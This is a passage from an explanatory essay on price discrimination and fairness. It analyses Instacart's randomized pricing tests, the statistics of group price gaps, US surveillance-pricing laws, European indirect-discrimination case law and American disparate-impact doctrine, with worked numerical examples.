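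Instacart at first defended the tests, but ended them on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the report appeared. It said they had "missed the mark for some customers". According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, shops and food brands may still use the platform to test promotions and discounts on different customers.

### Why a separate draw for each person treats groups alike

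A price drawn separately for each shopper is unrelated to group membership, so the expected group gap is zero however segregated the city is and however different the groups' incomes are. The actual gap will differ from zero by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\mathrm{SD}(\text{gap})=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the price and the n's are the numbers of shoppers in the two groups. For the Seattle crackers, σ is about 27 cents. With 20 shoppers in each group, the gap would typically be about 9 cents either way. With 10,000 in each, it would be less than half a cent.

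The investigation's best-known figure is Groundwork Collaborative's estimate that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a household spends on groceries. Instacart called this "completely wrong", partly because it applied the results of short-term random tests to a whole year. The objection is a good one if the company redrew the groups often, because luck also evens out for one household over many shopping trips. With a new draw each week and a standard deviation of 3%, luck would typically move the household's annual bill up or down by about $70. A household would pay $1,200 more than its neighbour only if it got the most expensive basket all year and the neighbour always got the cheapest.

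### Drawing by district, and using what the test reveals

The calculation changes if everyone in a delivery area gets the same random price. Take the two areas from the beginning, where 80% of group A and 30% of group B live in area 1. The shop tosses a coin for each area to decide whether to charge €10 or €12. Half the time, both areas get the same price and the groups pay the same on average. A quarter of the time group B pays €1 more on average, and a quarter of the time group A does.

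Before the toss, the expected gap is still zero. Afterwards one group may be stuck with the higher price, and serving more customers will not reduce the difference. For independent draws with the same standard deviation σ in every district z, the variance of the gap is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{gap})=\sigma^2\sum_z\bigl[P(z\mid B)-P(z\mid A)\bigr]^2$$

The number of customers does not appear in this formula. Having many districts or drawing new prices frequently reduces the typical gap. If 1,000 equally busy shops each drew a price, with half serving only group A and half only group B, the gap's standard deviation would be about 6% of σ. With two areas, as in the example, it is 71%.

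Instacart says it assigned prices to individual shoppers at random within a location, so its tests should not have created a price gap between groups of customers at the same shop. But companies run such tests to learn how customers respond to prices, and what they learn may lead to a gap later.

Suppose a chain buys a cereal for €3 a box and tests two prices, €4 and €5, in two shops. Each shop offers each price to 100 people chosen at random.

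| | Sold at €4 | Sold at €5 | Profit at €4 | Profit at €5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop 1, with a rival next door | 50 | 20 | €50 | €40 |
| Shop 2, with no rival nearby | 50 | 40 | €50 | €80 |

During the test, both groups see an average price of €4.50. The chain then sets the most profitable price in each shop, which is €4 in shop 1 and €5 in shop 2. If 80% of group A and 30% of group B use shop 1, the average price offered to A falls to €4.20 and B's rises to €4.70. The test was fair to both groups, but its results were all the information the chain needed to set prices that produce this 50-cent gap.

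The test guarantees that both groups are offered the same expected price, but the average prices they pay still differ slightly. Group B's members buy more often at €5 because more of them use shop 2, so B pays about €4.40 per box sold and A about €4.32.

Nobody has shown that Instacart's partners used the test results to set different local prices. Instacart said the tests could help retailers decide where to invest in lower prices for all customers. But when it ended the tests, it said retailers could continue to vary prices from shop to shop.

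### One price for everyone and unequal access

A single fixed price gives everyone the same offer without a random draw, but people with less money may still be unable to buy. Slunge (2015), in *The Willingness to Pay for Vaccination against Tick-Borne Encephalitis*, surveyed about 1,500 people in Sweden about the vaccine for this viral infection, which can cause lasting damage to the nervous system. The recommended three doses cost 1,050 kronor, or roughly €105. The table gives vaccination rates in areas where ticks carry the disease, and the rates Slunge predicted if the vaccine were free.

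| Monthly household income before tax | Vaccinated at the market price | Predicted if free |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 kronor | 15% | 68% |
| 20,000 to 60,000 kronor | 31% | 78% |
| Above 60,000 kronor | 50% | 87% |

In both columns, the price is the same for everyone. At 1,050 kronor, the richest households are 35 percentage points more likely to be vaccinated than the poorest. Making the vaccine free nearly halves that difference, to 19 points. The rest remains because there are obstacles besides price, such as a lack of trust in vaccine recommendations and the time it takes to get vaccinated. The predictions rely on what people said they would do, and only about a quarter of those invited completed the survey.

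Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, give names to the two kinds of equality involved. Let P be the price someone is offered, and let D(P) be 1 if that person buys and 0 otherwise. Equal average prices and equal access then mean

$$E[P\mid A]=E[P\mid B]\qquad\text{and}\qquad E[D(P)\mid A]=E[D(P)\mid B]$$

They call the first *marginal price parity* and the second *access parity*. A uniform price always satisfies marginal price parity, but it satisfies access parity only if the same proportion of each group would buy at that price. Those proportions differed between rich and poor Swedes at both prices in the table.

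To equalise access, the seller would have to charge the groups different prices. If take-up among the richest households falls in a straight line from 87% to 50% as the price rises from zero to 1,050 kronor, it reaches 68% at about 540 kronor. Access would then be equal if the poorest households paid nothing and the richest paid about 540 kronor. Income is not a protected characteristic under the EU directives, but the same conflict between equal prices and equal access can arise for an ethnic group whose members have lower incomes on average.

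Kallus and Zhou used Slunge's survey to simulate a seller who wants as much revenue as possible.

| Pricing method | Low-income take-up | Revenue, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|
| One price for everyone | 24.2% | 313.6 |
| One price for each income group | 26.7% | 282.2 |
| Personalised prices | 27.5% | 318.8 |

The second row is puzzling because a seller allowed to charge two prices can always make them equal, so the best pair should never bring in less revenue than the best single price. The figures may come from different samples or estimates of demand, so I would not conclude from them that group prices reduce revenue.

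The comparison between the first and third rows makes more sense. Personalised prices increased take-up among low-income people by 3.3 percentage points and revenue by nearly 2%, because people with less money tended to be more sensitive to price and so got lower offers. These gains are modest for a method that profiles each buyer using survey answers a real seller might not have. In a second simulation, based on an experiment in which a lender offered borrowers random interest rates, personalised rates increased estimated borrowing by women and by people with low incomes, but reduced it among people with higher incomes.

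Personalised pricing can also hurt poorer customers. It favours people who respond strongly to price, and they are not always poor, as the Staples case showed. Kallus and Zhou report a similar concern about credit and insurance, where disadvantaged customers may be less able to compare offers. A seller who gives up profiling therefore can't use it to offer poor customers discounts or to exploit those who have no alternative.

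Access to vaccines can improve without user profiles. Slunge predicted that halving the price for everyone would raise the vaccination rate in risk areas from about 33% to 64%. This would need a subsidy, because a seller interested only in revenue has no reason to set the price that low. A published discount for people on low incomes would cost less. It would require proof of income, but no prediction of what anyone is willing to pay.

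### What the state laws cover

American legislators have focused on the data used to set prices. They often use the term "surveillance pricing", which roughly means using information about customers to decide what to charge them. The table summarises four state laws, based mostly on *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a survey by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Only the first two laws were in force at the start of December 2026.

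| State and starting date | What triggers the law | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 10 November 2025 | An algorithm sets a price using the consumer's personal data | Insurers, financial institutions, some subscription discounts |
| Maryland, 1 October 2026 | A large food shop or a delivery platform uses personal data to charge a particular consumer more for food | Promotions, loyalty schemes, differences in cost, some differences in location, supply or demand |
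| Connecticut, 1 July 2027 | A shop or delivery service customises a price for a person or group using personal data collected through technology | Discounts, loyalty schemes, justifiable differences in cost or market |
| New Jersey, 1 August 2027 | Anyone selling groceries varies the price because of personal data | Reasonable differences in cost, public discounts, voluntary loyalty schemes |

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act does not ban sellers from using personal data to set prices with an algorithm, but requires them to display the sentence "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". *Section 349-A Pricing* (New York State Senate, 2025), the text of the law, defines personal data as anything that could reasonably be linked to a specific consumer or device. It excludes location data that a ride company uses solely to calculate a fare from distance and duration.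 A fare that also rises with demand near the pick-up point, as in Chicago, does not clearly fit that exception, even if the company does not evaluate individual riders.

New York's attorney general must first tell the seller to stop, and can then seek penalties of up to $1,000 per violation without proving that anyone was harmed. The law therefore applies whether or not one group paid more than another. In January 2026 the attorney general asked Instacart about its compliance and complained that its disclosures were hard to find. The state's legislature has since passed a broader ban, the One Fair Price Act, but the governor had not signed it by early September.

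New Jersey's governor signed the Fair Price Protection Act on 23 July 2026. It covers food, household cleaners, toiletries and pet supplies, but not restaurant meals. According to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act, Prohibiting ‘Surveillance’ Pricing for Groceries* (2026), sellers may vary prices to reflect reasonable differences in the cost of serving customers, if they change the price no more than once in 24 hours. They may also offer public discounts to broad groups such as teachers or veterans. Penalties can reach $10,000 for a first offence and $20,000 for later ones. Skadden (2026) adds that New Jersey is the first state to let consumers sue over surveillance pricing.

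The New Jersey Legislature's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026) also requires a discount to be a real reduction from the price at which the seller recently and regularly offered the goods. This addresses another finding of the Instacart investigation. At one Safeway in Washington, every shopper could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

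Maryland's law comes closest to discrimination law. Besides restricting personalised food prices, it forbids shops to use data that reveal a protected characteristic "directly or by implication" if the effect is to deny the customer an advantage that others receive. If a supermarket inferred from purchases of halal meat that certain customers were Muslim and withheld a coupon from them, it would probably break the law, even if it never asked about religion. But the rule applies only when a shop uses such data, so it does not require anyone to compare the average prices that Muslims and non-Muslims pay. The other three laws contain no test of group effects either.

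Since January 2026, California has restricted pricing software that uses competitors' data. Such software can break the law even if it uses no information about customers. The rule is meant to prevent collusion between sellers, and it applies regardless of how the prices affect particular groups.

### How a seller can comply and still have a group gap

Some of these laws treat profiling and other uses of personal data alike. In New Jersey, a customer's address is probably personal data, so a delivery price that depends on it may need an exemption even if the shop predicts nothing about the customer. The shop can rely on the exemption for costs if it charges €2 more in area 2 because deliveries there cost €2 more, but not if it charges more because residents have few other shops. Even when the exemption applies, group B pays €1 more on average.

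New York's disclosure rule might apply to random prices even though the expected price gap between demographic groups is zero. To show each shopper the same price throughout a test, a platform might use account numbers to assign shoppers to price groups. An account number identifies a consumer, so the rule might apply on a literal reading. If the platform instead drew prices without using any information about the shopper, none of the four laws would seem to forbid the practice that caused the outcry over Instacart.

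Suppose the chain with two cereal prices runs its test by changing the shelf price from day to day, counting the boxes each shop sells, and keeping no customer records. It then charges €4 in one shop and €5 in the other, with everyone in the same shop paying the same price. Because the calculation uses no personal data, the chain need not display the warning in New York, and the restrictions in Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey do not apply. Members of group B still face prices 50 cents higher on average.

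Some supporters of New Jersey's law described its aim more broadly. In the state's announcement, one legislator said a product should have the same price "regardless of a person's background, neighborhood, or digital footprint". The Act prevents a shop from using someone's digital footprint to raise the price of cereal, but it does not require a chain to charge the same price in every neighbourhood. A rule that did would prevent shops from charging more where rent and wages are higher.

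Permitted loyalty schemes can also produce a price gap between groups. If a scheme takes €1 off a basket, and 80% of group A but only 50% of group B join, A's average discount is 30 cents larger than B's. This can happen even if the scheme offers everyone the same terms, perhaps because it requires a smartphone, which fewer members of B own.

In its 2026 pricing principles, Instacart promises the same item prices to everyone who shops at the same location at the same time, and says it will never use personal information to set them. It will still offer personalised discounts, so two customers may pay different amounts for the same goods. The promise also does not cover price differences between shops, which the supermarkets control. Anyone who thinks those differences unlawfully burden an ethnic group would have to rely on discrimination law, such as American disparate impact rules, where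 they apply to retail prices.

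## The European standard: judging a neutral rule by its effects

European discrimination law depends mainly on whether a rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage and whether there is a good enough reason for the rule, while American surveillance-pricing laws depend on whether a seller uses personal data. A seller or public body can therefore break European law by charging different prices in different areas, even if it uses no personal data.

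The European Convention on Human Rights binds all 46 member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's equal treatment directives apply only in its 27 member states, but they lead to much more direct obligations for companies.

### Article 14 and private companies

Article 14 of the Convention forbids discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, language, religion, property, birth "or other status". The list is open-ended, so judges can recognise further grounds. However, the article applies only to the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights, such as the right to education.

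Article 14 can apply even when the state has not breached another Convention right. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights found discrimination in education although it had earlier rejected, as inadmissible, a complaint based on the right to education alone. *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025), a report for the Council of Europe, is therefore slightly too narrow when it says that Article 14 can be used whenever a state has breached one of those rights. The facts must still concern a Convention right, which is hard to argue when someone is buying a stapler or a ride across town.

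Protocol No. 12, an addition to the Convention, removes this requirement, but only in countries that have ratified it. It forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of "any right set forth by law", and any discrimination by a public authority. If one of those countries shared out hospital relief by revenue, as the United States did, patients could challenge the formula under the Protocol without relying on another Convention right.

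Customers can't use either text to sue a shop. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues explain that the Convention binds states, but states must sometimes protect people from private companies. Someone who believed a company's prices were discriminatory would have to go through the national courts first, and could then complain to the European Court of Human Rights that the state had not protected them. The Court has declined to set out a general theory of how far this duty extends. In practice, a case against a seller depends on national law, much of which implements the EU directives.

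### School tests in Ostrava

In *D.H.*, a case about Czech schools, the European Court of Human Rights explained in detail how to assess a neutral rule with unequal effects. Czech law provided special schools, with a more basic curriculum, for children with "mental deficiencies". Head teachers decided which children to place there using intelligence tests, and a parent had to consent. According to the applicants, the usual tests were versions of two well-known ones, the Wechsler and the Stanford-Binet. The law on placements did not mention ethnicity.

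Eighteen Roma children brought the case after the authorities placed them in special schools in Ostrava. They relied on questionnaires sent in 1999 to the head teachers of the city's 8 special schools and 69 primary schools. The table shows the results, with the missing counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Pupils in Ostrava | In special schools | In ordinary primary schools | Share in special schools |
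|---|---|---|---|
| Roma | 762 | about 750 | 50.3% |
| Others | 598 | about 32,600 | 1.8% |

A Roma child was about 28 times as likely as another child to be in a special school (the judgment gives the figure as 27). In 2006 a smaller panel of judges nevertheless rejected the case by six votes to one. The Grand Chamber, which rehears important cases, reversed that decision by 13 votes to four, according to Romea's *Document*.

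As in the Bologna case against Deliveroo, the applicants first had to present facts from which the judges could presume discrimination. Statistics are enough if they are "reliable and significant". The Czech government objected that the figures reflected the head teachers' opinions, since nobody kept official records of pupils' ethnicity. The judges accepted that the figures might not be entirely reliable, but the government had offered no others and had itself reported that Roma made up 80% to 90% of pupils in some special schools.

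The difference was also too large for ordinary recording errors to explain. Even if half of the 762 pupils recorded as Roma in special schools were not Roma, a Roma child would still have been about 12 times as likely as another child to be in a special school.

Once the applicants had established a presumption of discrimination, the burden of proof shifted to the government, which had to show that the difference resulted from objective factors unrelated to ethnic origin. The applicants did not have to prove that anyone had intended to discriminate. The judges reasoned that without this shift, indirect discrimination would be extremely difficult to prove.

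The government could still defend the placements by showing that they pursued a legitimate aim by proportionate means. The judges interpret this defence as strictly as possible where a difference in treatment is based on race or ethnic origin. They accepted that the government wanted to help children with special educational needs, but not that the tests justified the outcome. All the children sat the same tests, which were designed for the majority population. The Czech authorities had admitted in 1999 that Roma children of average or above-average intelligence often ended up in special schools because of their results. Revenue in the American hospital formula understated the needs of Black communities, much as the tests probably understated the abilities of Roma children.

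The government also argued that the parents had consented. They had signed a pre-completed form that did not describe the alternatives, so the judges doubted that their consent was informed. The judges added that nobody can waive the right not to suffer racial discrimination. A company would therefore be unwise to rely on customers' acceptance of its terms.

The judges found that the system harmed Roma children as a group, so they did not examine the 18 cases individually, and they awarded each applicant €4,000. The government could not have won by showing that it had placed one of the applicants correctly.

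The tests evaluated individual children, so this system did profile them. But the judges' reasoning does not depend on profiling, and it would apply equally to a rule that assigned children to schools by street.

The disparity continued after the judgment. The Czech Republic had already replaced its special schools before the ruling, but Justice Initiative's *DH and Others v Czech Republic* reports that nearly 30% of Roma children were still in renamed versions of them, compared with 2% of other children. The organisation has repeatedly pressed the Council of Europe about Czech compliance.

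### Treating different situations differently

A state can also discriminate by treating people the same when it should treat them differently. The leading case is *Thlimmenos v. Greece* (2000). Greece had refused to appoint a man as a chartered accountant because of a serious criminal conviction. He was a Jehovah's Witness, and his offence was refusing to wear a military uniform. The rule applied to everyone with such a conviction, but it did not distinguish his religious objection from an offence such as fraud.

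In *D.H.*, the European Court of Human Rights cited *Thlimmenos* for the principle that failing to correct an inequality through different treatment can itself breach Article 14. The Roma children argued instead that they had been treated less favourably than other children in a comparable situation.

A biased test needs to be replaced with a better one, but when a rule ignores a difference that ought to count, someone has to find out who is affected. The Bologna judge faced this second problem with Deliveroo's ranking, which treated couriers on strike the same as those who missed work without a good reason.

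A profile-free system lacks the information to recognise an exception, but its operator can let people ask for one. A grocer who charges €5 for a missed delivery could waive the fee for customers who show they were in hospital. The grocer would learn something about the customers who ask, but would not need to evaluate them or collect data about the rest. Article 14 requires different treatment only "in certain circumstances", so the state would not have to make the grocer accept every good excuse.

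### Electricity meters six metres up

The EU's Racial Equality Directive covers goods and services offered to the public, as does the gender directive at issue in the Test-Achats ruling on insurance premiums. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered how the Racial Equality Directive applies to a practice that varied only by district.

CHEZ, a Bulgarian electricity company, installed its meters 1.7 metres above the ground in most places, but 6 metres up in districts where many Roma lived. The company said this prevented tampering and theft. A woman named Nikolova complained that she could not check her meter. The practice involved no profiling, because the company set the height by district and did not evaluate individual customers.

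As Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts, Nikolova said she was not Roma, but the Court of Justice held that the directive protected her anyway. By the same reasoning, a member of group A who pays €12 for delivery in area 2 might be able to challenge a price that disadvantages group B.

The Court of Justice said that the practice would be direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most people in the district. Otherwise it could still be indirect discrimination, even if the disadvantage was not serious. CHEZ therefore could not defend the practice by showing that it treated Roma and non-Roma neighbours alike.

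The Bulgarian judges had to decide whether the practice was discrimination, and if so which kind, and whether CHEZ could justify it. The Court of Justice told them to interpret the justification strictly. They had to consider whether the high meters were necessary to prevent theft, and whether the harm to residents was out of proportion to that aim. This puts a heavy burden on a company that treats a whole district as suspect, since most of the people affected may never have tampered with a meter.

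### The Princeton Review under EU law

Zuiderveen Borgesius applies the same test to prices, using an imaginary online bookshop that charges, on average, 20% more in streets where most residents are Roma, because this increases its profit. The same steps would apply to The Princeton Review's tutoring prices if the company had charged them in the EU.

There is no evidence that the company chose its prices because of ethnicity, so a claim of direct discrimination would probably fail. Pricing by postcode is a neutral practice on its face. ProPublica's finding that Asian residents were more likely than others to live in a higher-priced area would be good evidence of a disadvantage, and the lack of intent would not help the company.

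The company could object that the figures describe residents rather than buyers. It could instead argue that its prices varied by region, but a judge would still want to know why it charged more in the regions where more Asian Americans live.

The company would then have to name a legitimate aim. Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks increasing profit might qualify, since profit is lawful and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to run a business. In the 2017 *Achbita* case, about an employee dismissed for wearing a headscarf, the Court of Justice accepted that a company's wish to appear neutral to customers is legitimate in principle. But Zuiderveen Borgesius found no judgment that accepts profit itself as a legitimate aim, and the aims accepted in earlier cases, such as preventing fraud, were more specific. The Court of Justice has also held that a government can't justify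 discrimination merely by saying that it saves money, though it is debatable whether companies should be held to the same standard.

A company with a legitimate aim must still show that its pricing is appropriate and necessary. Showing that it is appropriate is easy, because charging different prices usually increases profit. Whether it is necessary depends on the alternatives. In the earlier cereal example, the chain made the most money by charging €4 in the shop with a rival next door and €5 in the other. The table compares this with charging the same price in both.

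| Price in shop 1 and shop 2 | Profit | Average price offered to A | Average price offered to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4 and €5 | €130 | €4.20 | €4.70 |
| €5 in both | €120 | €5.00 | €5.00 |
| €4 in both | €100 | €4.00 | €4.00 |

If the aim is to maximise profit, only the first row achieves it, so the price difference is always "necessary" and this part of the test can never rule it out. If the aim is to make a reasonable profit, either of the other rows might be enough. But charging €5 everywhere closes the gap by making group A pay more, and doesn't lower the price for group B. A judge who looked only for an alternative with a smaller gap could still prefer it.

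The last step is to weigh the company's interest against the harm to customers. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests that a price difference of hundreds of euros is more troubling than one of a few euros, and that it matters whether the product is a necessity and the seller has a monopoly. The price of The Princeton Review's most expensive package varied by $1,800, which counts against the company, but private tutoring is not a necessity like food. He concludes that judges have some freedom to decide either way.

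The company would have a much stronger case if it could show that tutors cost more in the regions where it charges more. Covering local costs is a more specific aim than profit, and a lower price everywhere might not achieve it.

### A postcode price that passed the test

Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues report that the Dutch equality body assessed a real price of this kind in 2014, when it advised Dazure, a company that sold life insurance online. Dazure used each customer's postcode to help set the premium, and charged more in low-income areas because people with low incomes die younger on average.

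The equality body found that the premiums disadvantaged people with an immigrant background, because they have lower incomes on average. But it accepted Dazure's aim of selling cheap insurance with little paperwork. It consulted two academics, who confirmed that income is a good predictor of life expectancy. It concluded that no equally practical alternative would avoid indirect discrimination, and that the disadvantage was proportionate to the aim, so Dazure could keep its postcode premiums.

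This was advice rather than a court judgment, and the phrase "just as practical" gives considerable weight to the company's convenience. Asking customers for their actual income would have made premiums more accurate for individuals, but people with an immigrant background would still have paid more on average. Dazure's method overcharged well-paid people who lived in poor streets. Discrimination law largely does not address such errors unless they affect a protected group more than others.

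### People the directives leave out

Neither Dutch equality law nor the EU directives forbid discrimination by income, so Dazure's low-income customers could not object to higher prices on the ground that they were poor. If Staples had used its pricing rule in Europe, poorer customers would have had a claim under the directives only if the rule also disadvantaged women, men or an ethnic group.

Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that if wealth were a protected characteristic, rich people might challenge progressive taxes. Protecting only disadvantaged people would avoid this. French law already includes economic vulnerability as a protected ground, and Austrian law includes social standing.

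Some people have a claim under the directives as workers but not as customers. A Seventh-day Adventist who can't work on Saturdays may be able to challenge a shift-booking rule that rewards Saturday work. The same person has no claim under the directives if the cheap grocery delivery slots are all on Saturdays, because the directives cover religion, age and disability only at work. Many EU countries have filled this gap in their own laws. In 2008 the European Commission proposed a directive to fill it across the EU, but the proposal had not been adopted by 2020, and Xenidis still listed the gap in December 2025.

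### Finding the evidence

People with a claim may never discover it, because a customer sees one price and does not know what others pay, let alone what an ethnic group pays on average. Xenidis notes that shifting the burden of proof helps little if claimants can't find enough evidence to trigger the shift, and that some courts require a lot of evidence. The Court of Justice held in the *Meister* case that discrimination law does not generally entitle possible victims to information from the other side.

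Data protection law can help, but mainly where a company makes automated decisions about individuals. An Austrian phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score, and in 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the credit-scoring company had used her data. EU consumer law also requires sellers to tell customers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price.

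A seller who charges everyone in an area the same price probably has no such duties. Avoiding profiling may therefore leave customers with fewer legal means of finding out how the seller set its prices. If the prices are public, outsiders can still compare them with census figures, as ProPublica did. This is harder when prices change every minute, or when the algorithm allocates something rather than setting a published price.

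Companies also have trouble checking their own systems. The GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health, even to look for discrimination. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only in systems it classes as high-risk. An online grocer checking whether its delivery prices disadvantaged an ethnic group would probably need customers' explicit consent or have to rely on census data.

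The European Commission proposed a law that would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing harm. If a company refused, the judge could have presumed that it had failed to meet its obligations. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### The 2026 Recommendation and the AI treaty

On 4 March 2026 the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's member states, adopted *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on equality and artificial intelligence*. It is not binding, and nearly all its provisions describe what governments "should" do or consider doing. Several address the lack of evidence.

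| Paragraph | What governments should do |
|---|---|
| 14.2 | Review their rules on collecting equality data, meaning data that help to reveal discrimination, while respecting privacy |
| 19 | Consider giving equality bodies and other authorities the right to obtain information about AI systems and test them |
| 20 | Introduce or maintain impact assessments, which providers and users of AI systems carry out before a system goes into use and repeat later |
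| 25 | Apply existing rules of evidence or consider new ones, including a shift in the burden of proof, notably where a company is accused of taking no measures against bias |

The right to test systems could make the most difference to pricing. An equality body with access to Uber's fare algorithm could determine whether different riders get different fares for the same trip, which outsiders in Chicago could not. The AI Act already lets equality bodies ask for tests, but only of high-risk systems and only if the documents they have obtained are not enough. It also requires some companies to assess the effects on fundamental rights when they use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Xenidis's account of that duty does not mention groceries, tutoring or car insurance.

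Paragraph 25 could help in disputes like the one over Amazon's delivery areas, where the company kept the relevant records to itself. If a company had not checked for bias, a judge might presume discrimination on weaker evidence than usual. This would give companies a reason to check, but it would also expose small firms to claims they could not easily afford to rebut.

Paragraph 2 says that discrimination can occur "by proxy", using the term in its broadest sense, in which correlation with a protected characteristic is enough. Taken literally, this covers almost any price that varies by place. But the Recommendation is meant to be applied in line with Article 14 and its case law, under which a government can still justify a difference in treatment. The paragraph is better read as a warning that using neutral information can still lead to discrimination than as a ban on using anything correlated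 with ethnicity.

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a Council of Europe treaty, also addresses discrimination. Article 10 requires countries to adopt or maintain measures to ensure that activities involving AI systems respect equality and the prohibition of discrimination under the law that already applies to them. It therefore does not create a new test for prices. The article also commits countries to measures aimed at overcoming inequalities.

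The treaty would be binding, but it is not yet in force. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only the EU had ratified it, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. It needs five ratifications, including three by member states of the Council of Europe, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. At least four more are therefore needed, including three by member states, since the EU is not one.

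Countries that join the treaty can choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply its principles to them. The EU says it will do so through the AI Act, so the treaty may add little for companies there.

The Recommendation and the treaty concern AI systems, which the treaty defines as machines that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Xenidis points out that some automated systems follow fixed rules and are too simple to count as AI, but can still discriminate. A delivery price list with two zones is probably such a system, and so is a formula that gives every hospital 2% of its revenue. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to these systems, as it applied to electricity meters.

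## The American standard: the dispute over disparate impact

Europe's test for whether a neutral rule discriminates comes largely from the United States, where the Supreme Court first set it out in 1971. European and American policy have since diverged. In March 2026 the Council of Europe urged governments to make algorithmic discrimination easier to prove. A month later an American regulator declared that federal credit law does not forbid unequal effects.

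### From a power plant to housing credits

Until 1965, Duke Power, an electricity company, openly confined Black workers at one North Carolina plant to the lowest-paid department. It required a high-school diploma for jobs in the other departments, and on the day the Civil Rights Act's employment rules took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new applicants. Neither requirement mentioned race. But in the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

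In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate in its job requirements. White workers hired before the company required a diploma were doing the better jobs satisfactorily without one, so the diploma did not seem to measure anything the work needed. The Court held that an employer may not use a requirement that shuts out Black applicants unless the requirement relates to job performance.

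Later judgments and a 1991 statute turned this into three steps. The worker first identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disproportionate effect on a protected group. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Federal guidelines from 1978 gave a rough guide to the first step, treating a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as a sign of disproportionate effect. For Duke Power's diploma rule, the census figures give a ratio of 35% (12 ÷ 34).

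The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that similar claims are possible in housing. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, a charity claimed that a state agency had given developers tax credits for too many low-income housing projects in mostly Black parts of Dallas and too few in mostly white suburbs. The agency chose between building projects and did not evaluate tenants, so this was close to a profile-free allocation.

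The charity won the legal question by five votes to four, but the majority added a "robust causality" requirement. A claimant must show that a specific policy of the defendant caused the statistical disparity. When the case went back to Texas, the trial judge ruled against the charity in 2016 because it had not identified such a policy.

Courts disagree about what robust causality means. In 2019 a federal appeals court considered a claim against landlords near Dallas who refused tenants with government housing vouchers. Most voucher holders there were Black, but the court dismissed the claim, partly because the landlords had not caused that racial disparity. By this reasoning, the shop with two delivery areas would win easily, since it did not decide where the members of group B live.

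That reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. Duke Power had not caused the difference in schooling between Black and white men, but it lost because it required schooling for employment. Likewise, the shop did not cause segregation, but it chose to charge more in area 2. It is more natural to ask whether the gap would exist without the defendant's policy, and here it would not exist if the price did not vary by area.

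### Where the test applies

No general American law forbids unjustified unequal effects, so the Supreme Court looks at the wording of each statute. In 2015 it said that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if the text refers to the consequences of actions and that interpretation fits the law's purpose. The employment law forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" someone's status as an employee, and the housing law forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable because of race.

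| Field | Main federal law | Disparate impact in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Workers can sue |
| Housing, including mortgages | Fair Housing Act | Tenants, buyers and borrowers can sue |
| Other credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A new federal rule says the Act does not cover it |
| Programmes that receive federal money | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Private claimants have had to prove intent since 2001 |
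| Ordinary retail prices | Section 1981, a law dating from 1866 | Claimants must prove intentional racial discrimination |

Ordinary retail prices mostly fall outside the disparate impact test. The Civil Rights Act's provisions on businesses open to the public list hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment, but not ordinary shops. Section 1981 gives people of every race the same right to make contracts, including purchases in a shop, but it doesn't cover sex, and the Supreme Court held in 1982 that it forbids only intentional discrimination. A customer who objected to Staples' prices would therefore have had no federal claim based on the prices' effects alone, even with proof that one ethnic group paid more.

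### The Princeton Review under the American test

To sue The Princeton Review under Section 1981 over its tutoring prices, an Asian American family in Flushing would have to prove that the company charged them more because of their race. Nobody has found evidence that it did.

Suppose, however, that the three-step test did apply. ProPublica's ratio of 1.8 looks like strong evidence for the first step, but whether it would pass the 80% guideline depends on how common the higher prices were. Let h be the share of non-Asian residents who lived in a higher-priced area, so that the share of Asian residents was 1.8h. The guideline compares the shares who got the lowest price:

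$$\frac{1-1.8h}{1-h}<0.8\quad\text{exactly when}\quad h>0.2$$

If 30% of non-Asian residents faced a higher price, the figure would be 0.66, well below the guideline. If only 5% did, the same ratio of 1.8 would give a figure of 0.96, which meets the guideline. The guideline was written for hiring, where there are only two outcomes, so a judge would also want to know how many dollars were at stake.

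The ZIP-code price list is a specific policy to challenge, which the Texas charity lacked. The company could still argue that it had not caused Asian Americans to live in New York and California. At the second step, it would point to local costs and competition, as it did when ProPublica asked.

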